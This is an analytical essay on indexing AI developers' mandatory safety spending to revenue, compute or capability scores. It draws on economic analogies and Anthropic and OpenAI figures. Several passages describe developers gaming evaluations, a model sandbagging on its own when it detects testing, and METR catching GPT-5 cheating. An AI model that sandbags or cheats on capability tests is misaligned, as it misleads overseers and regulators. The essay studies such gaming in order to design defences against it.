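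The comparison of disasters is weak, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. Each doubling of the estimated damage moves the threshold by only 5 points. If the worst AI attack had cost $1 billion, the same reasoning would give 216 instead of 205. The larger problem is that the size of one theft depends on how much money a particular exchange held and how well it guarded that money. ptd also pairs the hack with the strongest public model of the time, which the attackers may not have used.

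The nuclear comparison has a different fault, which is that it applies the 25% share to AI without the safety standard that produced it. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use limits on risk to work out which safety measures are adequate. A plant's safety share is therefore whatever adequate measures cost, and would presumably have been 50% if they had cost that much.

Growth in computing makes the proposal look better. Anthropic's figures imply that about 4% of its total compute went to safety in the summer of 2026. Suppose a developer raised this share to 25% over 2.4 years while its total compute grew fourfold a year. The total would grow about 28-fold and the share 6.25-fold, so safety compute would grow about 174-fold. That happens to be close to the assumed 147-fold increase in danger. If total compute only doubled each year, safety compute would grow about 33-fold.

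ptd takes the objection about timing most seriously. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that AI will outperform top human experts at an ECI of about 210. If ECI rises 15 points a year, developers would reach the 25% minimum only four months before that. ptd says the request "seems like a bad joke" next to the AI Futures Project's own plan, which could impose the same minimum without waiting for any score. But ptd thinks companies might accept the request, and that it would set a precedent for stronger measures.

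### Disputed scores

Any such schedule needs a score that people can agree on. METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that is a difference of about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress.

If a schedule rose in a straight line from 4% of compute at an ECI of 169 to 25% at 205, each ECI point would add 0.58 percentage points to the obligation. A developer that spends $39 billion a year on compute, about what Anthropic was spending in late 2026, would owe an extra $230 million a year for each point, so a dispute over 23 points would be worth more than $5 billion a year.

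Some disputes are about the software around a model, known as a *harness*, which passes information to the model and stores its notes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle-like games that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, but the higher score seems more relevant to a safety floor, because an attacker would use the best harness available.

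Other disputes concern the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, and nobody knows the net effect for a particular model.

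A model's name doesn't show which version an evaluator tested, either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. On one of them, a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as an earlier one.

Even the overall trend is in dispute. The think tank IFP points out that the Mythos models started a new and higher trend in Anthropic's own benchmarking, but Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

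### When a low score pays

All these disputes took place while developers wanted their models to score well. Under a capability index, a lower score would mean less safety work, so developers would have a reason to want low scores. The EU AI Act already creates a small version of this incentive. As Maldonado describes, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can escape the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Banks have a similar incentive when they estimate their own risks to calculate how much capital they need.

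*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. A developer could lower its model's measured capability by making less of this effort, for example by giving the model less time to reason, a poor harness or only one attempt. A model with a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt looks fairly harmless in a single trial, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 65%. A developer that reported only the single trial would be reporting a true result, and someone would have to run the other nine trials to show what it left out.

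The developer could also submit an early checkpoint, as the AISI results suggest, or delay testing. If a model is ready in January but the official test is in July, six months of progress at 15 points a year amounts to 7.5 points. On the straight-line schedule above, the delay would save the $39 billion developer about $850 million over the half-year.

A developer could also choose which benchmark results to publish. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because so few scores don't give a reliable estimate. If a law used the same cut-off, a developer could stay out of the index by publishing only three results. If it published four or more, it could pick the benchmarks on which its models do worst.

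*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. A developer could train a model to sandbag on dangerous tasks while leaving the ability intact. A sufficiently capable model might also sandbag without anyone asking it to, if it can tell that it is being tested.

The obvious defence is to have outsiders run the tests, with as much time and computing as a determined attacker would have, and for the regulator to use the highest score anyone obtains. A developer would then gain nothing from running a weak test of its own. Outsiders still need information from the company. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made it more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also caught the model cheating in many cases. Evaluators have to decide whether to count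 such results, and under an index a developer would argue for leaving them out.

### The pull of marketing

Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep their public scores high. Suppose the developer that would save $230 million a year for each ECI point had Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year. If scoring one point lower reduced its sales by 1%, it would lose $680 million in revenue. Even after subtracting the cost of serving those customers, the loss would be more than twice the saving. The 1% is invented, but companies choose between models partly by comparing benchmarks, and a developer near the top would presumably want to avoid dropping a place.

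This protection fails if the developer can show customers one score and the regulator another. For example, it could advertise its coding results and report a mediocre average to the regulator. A rule could count the highest result the developer publishes anywhere. The developer might then stop publishing benchmark results and rely on demonstrations and customers' recommendations, which would leave the public knowing less about the models than it does now.

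Carmakers had an incentive to report low numbers and no commercial pressure to report high ones. From 2009, the EU set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sold, as measured in a standard laboratory test. Buyers also wanted cars with low fuel consumption ratings, and several countries taxed cars by their official emissions. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official ratings with how much fuel Dutch drivers actually used. In the mid-2000s, cars used a little over 10% more fuel on the road than in the test, and by 2014 they used around 50% more.

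A gap of that size can cancel a large improvement. Suppose a car's official consumption falls from 6 litres per 100 kilometres to 4.5, a cut of 25%. If the gap widens from 10% to 50% over the same period, consumption on the road rises slightly, from 6.6 litres to 6.75, even though the car passes a much stricter limit.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers probably gained overall. Gaming the test was cheaper than building more efficient cars, and the savings lowered prices by more than the misleading ratings cost drivers. The lower prices did nothing to offset the harm to the climate. An AI developer's customers could likewise get cheaper models while everyone else faces more risk, so a regulator shouldn't expect those customers to complain.

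The European evidence probably overstates the problem for public AI models, because marketing gives developers the opposite incentive. It is a better guide to models that developers keep internal.

### Models nobody outside can test

An internal model isn't sold to customers, so a developer loses nothing if its score looks low. It may also be the company's most dangerous model. TheZvi argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in Anthropic's pace. Including internal models made the acceleration hard to deny and raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

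A floor based on a developer's best released model would reward developers for using better models internally without releasing them. The index should instead be based on the best model in use anywhere in the company, with tests on fixed dates so that the developer can't avoid one by postponing a release. But a regulator would have to know that an unreleased model exists, and Epoch AI can only score models with published results.

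Outside evaluators have begun to get some of this access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a six-person Apollo team will spend four months examining selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased. The selection would matter a great deal if money depended on the result, because a developer could offer its weaker checkpoints. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

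Four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks on the study of its research speed. Mother Jones reports that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation. So far developers have given evaluators access voluntarily, when a high score did not oblige them to do extra safety work. Under a capability index it would, so evaluators would need a legal right to see every model, choose which checkpoint to test and decide how much effort to put into drawing out its capabilities.

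## Steps, slopes and combinations of indexes

How much a developer gains by lowering its score depends on the shape of the schedule. On the straight-line path to 25% of compute at an ECI of 205, a developer with a yearly compute bill of $39 billion would save about $230 million a year for each point it lowered its score. If the requirement instead jumped from 4% to 25% at 205, scoring 204 instead of 205 would save that developer $8.2 billion a year, and a one-point reduction anywhere else on the scale would save it nothing.

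Economists call such a jump a notch. In the earlier gaming model, a developer under a floor of 5% of research spending hides $200 million of its budget and owes $10 million less. Suppose the floor instead rises by $100 million at every multiple of $2 billion, which is equally steep on average. A developer that gets below a step saves J, the whole size of the jump, however little it has to hide. Hiding m units costs cm²/2, so getting below the step pays if the budget exceeds it by less than:

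√(2J/c)

With the same c as before, this comes to about $890 million. Every developer with a true budget between $4 billion and $4.89 billion would therefore report just under $4 billion. If budgets are spread evenly, about 45% of developers are close enough to a step to do this, and the average shortfall is $45 million instead of $10 million. Smaller steps of $25 million every $500 million would reduce the average shortfall to about $22 million, although nearly nine in ten developers would then underreport to get below a step.

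A regulator can remove the notch by applying a higher rate only to the part of the index above each threshold, as most income taxes do. Duties measured in money, compute or staff time can rise gradually in this way, but a rule still needs steps for duties such as registering with a regulator, which a developer either does or doesn't do.

### Staying below the line

American securities law has a well-studied notch. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to attest to their assessment. From 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these duties for companies whose public float, the market value of shares not held by insiders, was below $75 million.

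Section 404's duties were expensive enough to be worth avoiding. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) uses the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment, because similar companies on either side of it had to follow different rules. It finds that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but imposed costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. An earlier draft found that their audit fees doubled in the first year.

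Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies kept themselves small. They compared exempt companies with companies of up to $150 million in market value that the SEC already classed as above the $75 million threshold. Until late 2005, a company in that class could leave it only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years, so it gained nothing by falling back below $75 million. They also made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the law existed, and measured how the difference between the groups changed. Their sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

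After the law, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the comparison group, to have a float (the value of shares in outside hands) under $75 million a year later. The average likelihood across the whole sample was 77%. Exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measured the float on one day each year, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter, and in that quarter the companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. They did these things less when they were further from the $75 million threshold.

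Some of these responses would be welcome from an AI developer. If a developer cancels a training run to stay below a step, the risk has probably fallen. A step in an index that is hard to fake therefore works like a soft cap on AI development. But delaying an invoice until January, like announcing bad news in the right quarter, does nothing for safety. The choice of index also affects how companies can stay below a step. As *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) explains, a threshold based on the value of a company's shares makes borrowing cheaper relative to issuing more shares.

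A regulator can make it less useful for a company to dip temporarily below a threshold. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the threshold for its largest class of companies from $700 million to $2 billion. The new test would use an average share price over ten trading days, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework*, and a company would have to be above the threshold two years running, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*. An AI rule could similarly use a two-year average of spending or compute. It could also make a higher status hard to leave, as the original $75 million rule did, but that would give developers even more reason never to cross the threshold.

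France has a similar notch at 50 employees, where duties on consulting staff, profit sharing and accounting begin. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated the cost of these duties using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and the rules make labour more expensive for any firm that reaches 50 workers. They inferred the size of that expense from the distortion in firm sizes around the threshold, and found it equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. In a version of the study using data from 2002 to 2007, they estimated an overall loss below 1% of GDP if wages can adjust and above 5% if wages can't fall. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

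Later research casts doubt on how many firms really stopped growing. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* compared the sizes that employers declared on tax forms with sizes calculated from individual workers' social security records. The peak at 49 employees appears in the tax data but not in the social security data. Many employers had apparently hired a fiftieth worker without declaring it. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. Any estimate of the rules' cost that starts from the peak may therefore count false reports as lost growth.

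The French government already had the data it needed to catch these firms, because social security agencies had collected it for another purpose. An AI regulator could look for similar records, such as a cloud provider's invoices, to compare with what a developer reports. It couldn't rely on spotting a peak just below the threshold, as economists did among France's huge number of firms, because two or three AI developers could easily be there by chance.

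### A developer's own index or the industry's

A developer gains by gaming its figures because they set its floor. The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a way to break this link in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), a paper about regulated monopolies such as local utilities. If a regulator bases each company's price on that company's own costs, the company has little reason to cut them. Shleifer would base the price on the average costs of similar companies elsewhere, so that a company keeps whatever it saves.

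Applied to a safety floor with n developers, the idea gives:

F = k × (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n

A developer that lowers its index by m now lowers its floor by km/n instead of km. With ten developers, each has a tenth of the usual incentive to hide spending. In the gaming model, each would hide $20 million instead of $200 million, and the floor would be $1 million too low instead of $10 million. Hiding spending also gives a developer less competitive advantage, because it saves every rival as much as it saves the developer taking the risk.

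Leaving a developer's own figure out of its average, as Shleifer did, completely removes its incentive to hide spending. But the developer can then raise its rivals' floors without raising its own by reporting a high figure. Either way, the method fails if developers collude, because ten developers that each hide $200 million lower everyone's floor by the full $10 million. Ten companies can agree on an accounting convention fairly easily, and they could do so openly through an industry association that publishes recommendations on how to count.

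A floor could also follow the highest value in the industry, such as the largest research budget or the best model's ECI. Only the leader could then lower the floor by hiding some of its value, and each unit it hid would lower the floor by the full k, as it would if the leader had its own index. Hiding more stops helping once the leader's reported value falls to that of the developer in second place, so this design works best when the lead is small. A leader far ahead of everyone else would control the whole industry's floor.

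The main drawback of both industry-wide designs is their cost to developers that are behind. Suppose three developers have research budgets of $20 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, and the rate is 5%. The percentages show the floor as a share of each developer's own budget.

| Research budget | Floor on own budget | Floor on the average budget | Floor on the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 billion (5%) | $400 million (2%) | $1 billion (5%) |
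| $3 billion | $150 million (5%) | $400 million (13%) | $1 billion (33%) |
| $1 billion | $50 million (5%) | $400 million (40%) | $1 billion (100%) |

No small developer could survive the obligation in the last column. Basing the obligation on the average is better, but it cuts the leader's obligation by 60% and still takes two-fifths of the smallest budget. An average was a fair standard for each company in Shleifer's model because the companies were alike, but AI developers differ too much for it to be fair to them.

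It seems better to set one percentage for all developers, which rises with the best ECI in the industry, and apply it to each developer's own resources. No follower could then lower its percentage by sandbagging, though any developer could still hide resources. A follower with a much weaker model would also have to meet a standard designed for a much stronger one, which is hard to justify unless the follower is likely to catch up soon.

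An industry-wide index also misses changes specific to one developer. If half of the unexpected variation in a developer's safety need comes from industry-wide changes and half from its own work, even a perfect measure of the industry has a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with that need. The index wouldn't register a developer's secret breakthrough, at least until that developer released a record-setting model.

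### Whether the floor should rise at all

The schedules discussed so far require more safety work as AI advances, and several also raise safety's share of resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about that share. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI developer during a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts.

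At full speed, this period takes 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. More capable models also speed up capability research, making it ten times as fast for the same compute by the end. A regulator can move compute into safety, but it can't let customers lose more than a set amount of service or delay any milestone by more than 12 months. Within those limits, it tries to minimize the chance of a permanent loss of control over AI.

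In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later risk:

monthly risk = (risk of running models this capable + risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk in every later month. Half of the developer's normal learning about safety comes from studying models already in use, so it needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes learning only 36% faster.

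Gan then compares rules that take the additional safety compute from customers rather than from capability research. Every rule in the table except full speed gives customers 11.5% less service over the period than they would otherwise receive.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
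| Up to twelve shares | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Under the rule with one change, the share drops when capability is 30% of the way to its endpoint. By Gan's formula for the dates, that happens about 12 months in, because progress is slowest at the start. Safety researchers still gain chips before and after the drop, because the developer's total compute keeps growing. Total compute and safety compute both quadruple in the first 12 months. Safety compute then drops by four-fifths, and doubles again before the end.

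Early safety research helps more because its results reduce all the risk still to come. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early on, while there is less of it and the models are worse. Gan shows that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls by at least 10% a month in the baseline, as long as neither share is at a limit. For the ratio to rise, the productivity of safety research would have to increase more than 3.2-fold over the period as AI improved, and even that may not be enough.

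This condition is the one most open to challenge. In the baseline, AI speeds up capability research tenfold but leaves the productivity of safety research unchanged. If AI researchers are as useful for safety as for capability, the case for spending early weakens a good deal. The baseline also assumes that knowledge never loses its value, so the case would also weaken if results from today's models didn't apply to later ones.

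Gan identifies three other assumptions behind the result. First, the regulator gives a unit of customer service the same weight at every date. In earlier economic models of existential risk, people value additional consumption less as they grow richer, and the share going to safety should rise. Second, the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts. If it continues, safety work late in the period is still useful, but this only slows the decline in the ratio. Third, learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of total compute, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to spend early.

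The extra compute should sometimes come from capability research instead of customers. In the baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can use all the compute that becomes free when capability research ends. But if capability research takes more than 64% of a developer's compute, slowing it sacrifices less per unit of risk removed. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from capability research. That 73% includes free users and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64%. When customers sacrifice more, the best rules also cut capability research, mostly near the start.

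The percentages in the table follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower it to 40%. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the best customer-funded rule lowers it to 14%. The model has one developer with no interests of its own, a regulator that can see and enforce every allocation, and a rival that appears only as the 12-month deadline. When Gan lets danger continue after the period, a constant share with the same service budget leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), finds that a developer that learns about safety first and then resumes development can keep close to the lowest monthly risk limit that any rule could meet. It uses the same model,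 so it isn't independent support.

The direction of Gan's result deserves more weight than the numbers, and it bears on ptd's proposal for 25% of compute at an ECI of 205. By the estimate ptd cites, AI will outperform top experts at an ECI of about 210, roughly where Gan's period ends. ptd's requirement would therefore reach its full level after most of the danger in Gan's model had passed, when Gan's best customer-funded rule would already have been at the 5% minimum for some time.

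In the model, however, the constant share of 14.8% reduces risk by about 17 percentage points, and better timing adds fewer than 7. A regulator that doubted Gan's assumptions could keep most of the benefit by requiring a constant share of compute, provided it set the share high enough from the start. This floor would still be indexed, since it would grow with the developer's compute.

### The highest of several floors

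A regulator doesn't have to choose a single index. It can calculate a floor from each of several and require the highest:

F = max(k₁X₁, k₂X₂, …)

A hypothetical rule requires the higher of 2% of revenue and 5% of research spending. Developer A has high revenue, while developer B is still mostly a research laboratory.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 billion | $0.2 billion |
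| Research spending | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| 2% of revenue | $0.8 billion | $4 million |
| 5% of research spending | $1 billion | $150 million |
| Safety floor | $1 billion | $150 million |

A floor based on revenue alone would require almost nothing of developer B. Averaging the amounts based on revenue and research spending would give $77 million, about half of what its research spending alone implies. Requiring both figures to be high, as the FRONTIER Act does for its triggers, exempts a developer that is small by one measure even if it is large by the other, whereas taking the higher figure would include it.

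The rule also limits what a developer can gain by gaming one index. Developer A can lower its obligation by hiding research spending until it reports $16 billion, at which point 5% of research equals 2% of revenue. Hiding more saves nothing unless it also hides revenue, so underreporting research alone can save it at most $200 million. The rule barely constrains Developer B, whose revenue-based floor is only $4 million. If the regulator added a capability schedule that required $120 million for a model like B's, hiding research could save B at most $30 million.

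Taking the highest floor costs developers more than they would expect from the individual rates. Suppose a developer needs $100 million of safety work, and two indexes each estimate this correctly on average but with a typical error of $40 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher estimate averages about $123 million. With three indexes it averages about $134 million. The regulator can lower the rates to compensate, or accept the excess in return for a smaller risk of requiring too little. With two indexes, the chance that both are too low is 25%, compared with 50% for either alone.

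Taking the highest of several indexes gives much less protection if they fail together. The highest of research spending, research compute and training compute would still fall as better algorithms reduced the money and compute needed for a given capability. Combining one of them with measured capability gives more protection, though a developer will dispute whichever figure is higher.

### Bank capital

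Banking regulators have tied capital requirements to a sensitive measure of risk and then added crude minimums. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. Under the first international rules, Basel I, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a flat capital requirement for each. This encouraged banks to make the riskiest loans in each category. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

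*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate those estimates were. German supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new system and others under the old one. Two banks might lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its probability of default, but only one bank's capital requirement would depend on its estimate.

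Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not, for the same company in the same year. This reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates that affected capital were also lower than actual default rates. If banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The gap was widest where banks gained most from low estimates, such as at banks short of capital, and it was also wider where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

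Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system even though the reported risk of the loans was lower, so the banks seem to have known how risky they were. A developer might similarly reveal its beliefs about a model that scored poorly on the regulator's tests, by charging a premium for the model or trusting it with the developer's most important research.

The underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its reported risk did not change significantly, so the banks don't appear to have simply rewritten their estimates. Behn and his co-authors think the new incentives degraded the banks' risk models over time. An AI developer's tests could deteriorate in the same way, through many small choices about which tasks to include and how much effort to put into testing, without anyone falsifying a result.

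Regulators let banks keep using their own risk models but added minimum requirements. The Basel III leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe the bank thinks they are. The later output floor requires a bank that uses its own models to count risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would produce.

This simplified example of how the limits combine ignores the extra buffers and the different kinds of capital. A bank has €100 billion of loans and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Those assets total €80 billion under the standard weights and €40 billion under the bank's own models.

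| Requirement | Calculation | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own models | 8% of €40 billion | €3.2 billion |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of €100 billion | €3 billion |
| Output floor | 8% of 72.5% of €80 billion | €4.64 billion |

The bank must hold €4.64 billion. It would still have to hold that much if it lowered its own estimate to €20 billion, so it gains nothing by adjusting its models to lower the estimate further.

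A safety floor could use the same design. Suppose a capability schedule, based partly on a developer's own tests, requires $200 million of safety work, and a cruder rule of 5% of research spending would require $500 million. If the developer had to spend at least 72.5% of the cruder rule's amount, it would owe $362.5 million. Low capability scores could then reduce its obligation by up to 27.5% from the cruder rule's amount, but a suspiciously low score couldn't reduce it to almost nothing.

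Crude limits can weaken the incentive to reduce risk. When the leverage ratio binds, a bank needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one that pays more interest, so it has a reason to choose the risky one. Likewise, when a spending-based minimum binds, a developer can't reduce its obligations by building a less dangerous model on the same budget. The limit should therefore bind mainly when the more sensitive index understates the risk. If it binds on every developer, the obligations are in effect indexed to spending.

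Bank capital is also much easier to regulate than safety work. Borrowers default every year, so Behn and colleagues could compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Nobody can check an AI developer's estimate of catastrophic risk that way. Capital also absorbs a loss whatever its cause, while safety spending helps only if the developer picks the right problems and does the work well.

The crude limits also suit banking better than AI. A bank can't lose much more on its loans than it has lent, so its total exposure roughly caps the damage to its balance sheet, whereas neither research spending nor compute caps the harm an AI model could do. The potential loss on €100 billion of loans changes little from year to year, so a 3% leverage ratio can stay in force for a decade without becoming much weaker. Efficiency gains would steadily weaken a backstop based on research spending or compute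 unless the regulator kept raising its rate.

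## How each index moved from early 2025 to late 2026

How often a regulator would have to adjust a rate depends on how quickly the indexes diverge. Anthropic offers the best record so far because it sells little besides AI models and has published results through September 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added the third-quarter results. The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited.

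### Seven quarters at Anthropic

Revenue and compute spending for the first quarter of 2025 can be estimated from other reported figures. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.56 billion, which Hindustan Times reports was 1,368% more than a year earlier, so revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was about $787 million. Subtracting that from the half-year total of $1.16 billion leaves about $376 million for the first quarter. Tom's Hardware reports revenue of $0.40 per dollar of compute in that quarter, which implies a compute and infrastructure bill of about $940 million. Calculating the bill from the growth in compute costs gives the same result.

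The figures for the later quarters come from the totals that Rijo and Sacra's *Anthropic* took from the filing, and are calculated by subtraction where necessary. Both series start at 100.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue index | Compute and infrastructure | Compute spending index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | 100 | $0.94 billion | 100 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 210 | $1.39 billion | 150 |
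| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 370 | $2.05 billion | 220 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 540 | $2.95 billion | 310 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 1,260 | $3.39 billion | 360 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 3,070 | $5.56 billion | 590 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 4,510 | $9.86 billion | 1,050 |

If a regulator had set a floor of $50 million for the first quarter of 2025, the floor for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $2.26 billion if indexed to revenue and $525 million if indexed to compute spending.

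The operating margin that Financial Express gives for the first half of 2025 implies costs of about $1.65 billion a quarter, so the original $50 million was roughly 3% of costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the compute floor would still have been 3% of costs, while the revenue floor would have reached 13% because customers had started paying a lot for Claude. That is a poor way to choose the share, even if 13% was the right share by then.

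Anthropic estimates that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. A floor set at 5% of revenue would have been $30 million lower for the quarter as a result.

A floor based on headcount would have moved least. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300, while revenue over the previous 12 months grew by about 1,200%. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase that September. If AI does most of the coding, headcount is a bad measure of how much development is happening.

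The starting date matters a great deal when growth is this fast. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and $5 billion by August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* puts it at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. On these figures, run-rate revenue rose 80-fold, while quarterly revenue rose 45-fold. Most of the difference comes from the dates, since the run-rate figures start several weeks before the middle of the first quarter of 2025 and end more than two months after the middle of the last quarter. If a law specified only "since the start of 2025", the floor could be nearly twice as high under one reading as under the other.

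InterCapital quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the business grew 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 alone. He was presumably giving an annualized rate, since InterCapital's own series shows the run rate rising from $9 billion to about $30 billion around that time. Tripling every quarter for a year gives growth of about 80-fold.

### OpenAI, computing and capability

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published accounts. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, an average of $925 million a quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with the matter for the $10 billion figure, which is nearly 11 times that average. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that revenue nearly tripled in the year to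 the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's grew about 12-fold over the same year.

Anthropic's filing offers one check on how reliable such leaks are. Before the amendment came out, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* relayed Bloomberg's report of third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The filing gave $16.96 billion and 15%, so the leaked revenue was within 1% but the leaked margin was four percentage points too low. This is only one case, but it suggests treating OpenAI's reported revenue as fairly solid and its reported losses with more caution.

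OpenAI's run rate is much less certain. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* reports that in October the company put it at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) dates the $50 billion figure to September. A 5% floor would have been $3.5 billion a year on the roughly $70 billion given to investors, $2.5 billion on the $50 billion figure, and $2 billion on four times third-quarter revenue.

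The next table adds measures of research, computing and capability.

| Index | Early 2025 | Latest | Early 2025 = 100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $0.38 billion (Q1) | $16.96 billion (Q3 2026) | 4,510 | Company accounts; first quarter derived |
| Anthropic's run rate | $1 billion (January) | $80 billion (October 2026) | 8,000 | Company figure at the start, Sacra's estimate at the end |
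| OpenAI's revenue | $0.93 billion (average quarter of 2024) | $10 billion (Q3 2026) | 1,080 | Press reports and an unnamed source; earlier base |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion (first half) | $5.93 billion (first half of 2026) | 490 | Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate; ends in June |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | $0.94 billion (Q1) | $9.86 billion (Q3 2026) | 1,050 | Company accounts; first quarter derived |
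| Anthropic's quantity of computing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 1,600 to 1,900 | Rough calculation from spending |
| Time horizon of a leading model | About 50 minutes | 11.3 hours to over 270 hours | 1,360 to over 32,400 | METR; tasks changed in between |

The research row is lower than the others partly because it doesn't cover the third quarter, when compute spending rose by 78%. Over the same half-years, computing for research grew slightly faster than total compute spending (3.8-fold) and far more slowly than revenue (14-fold).

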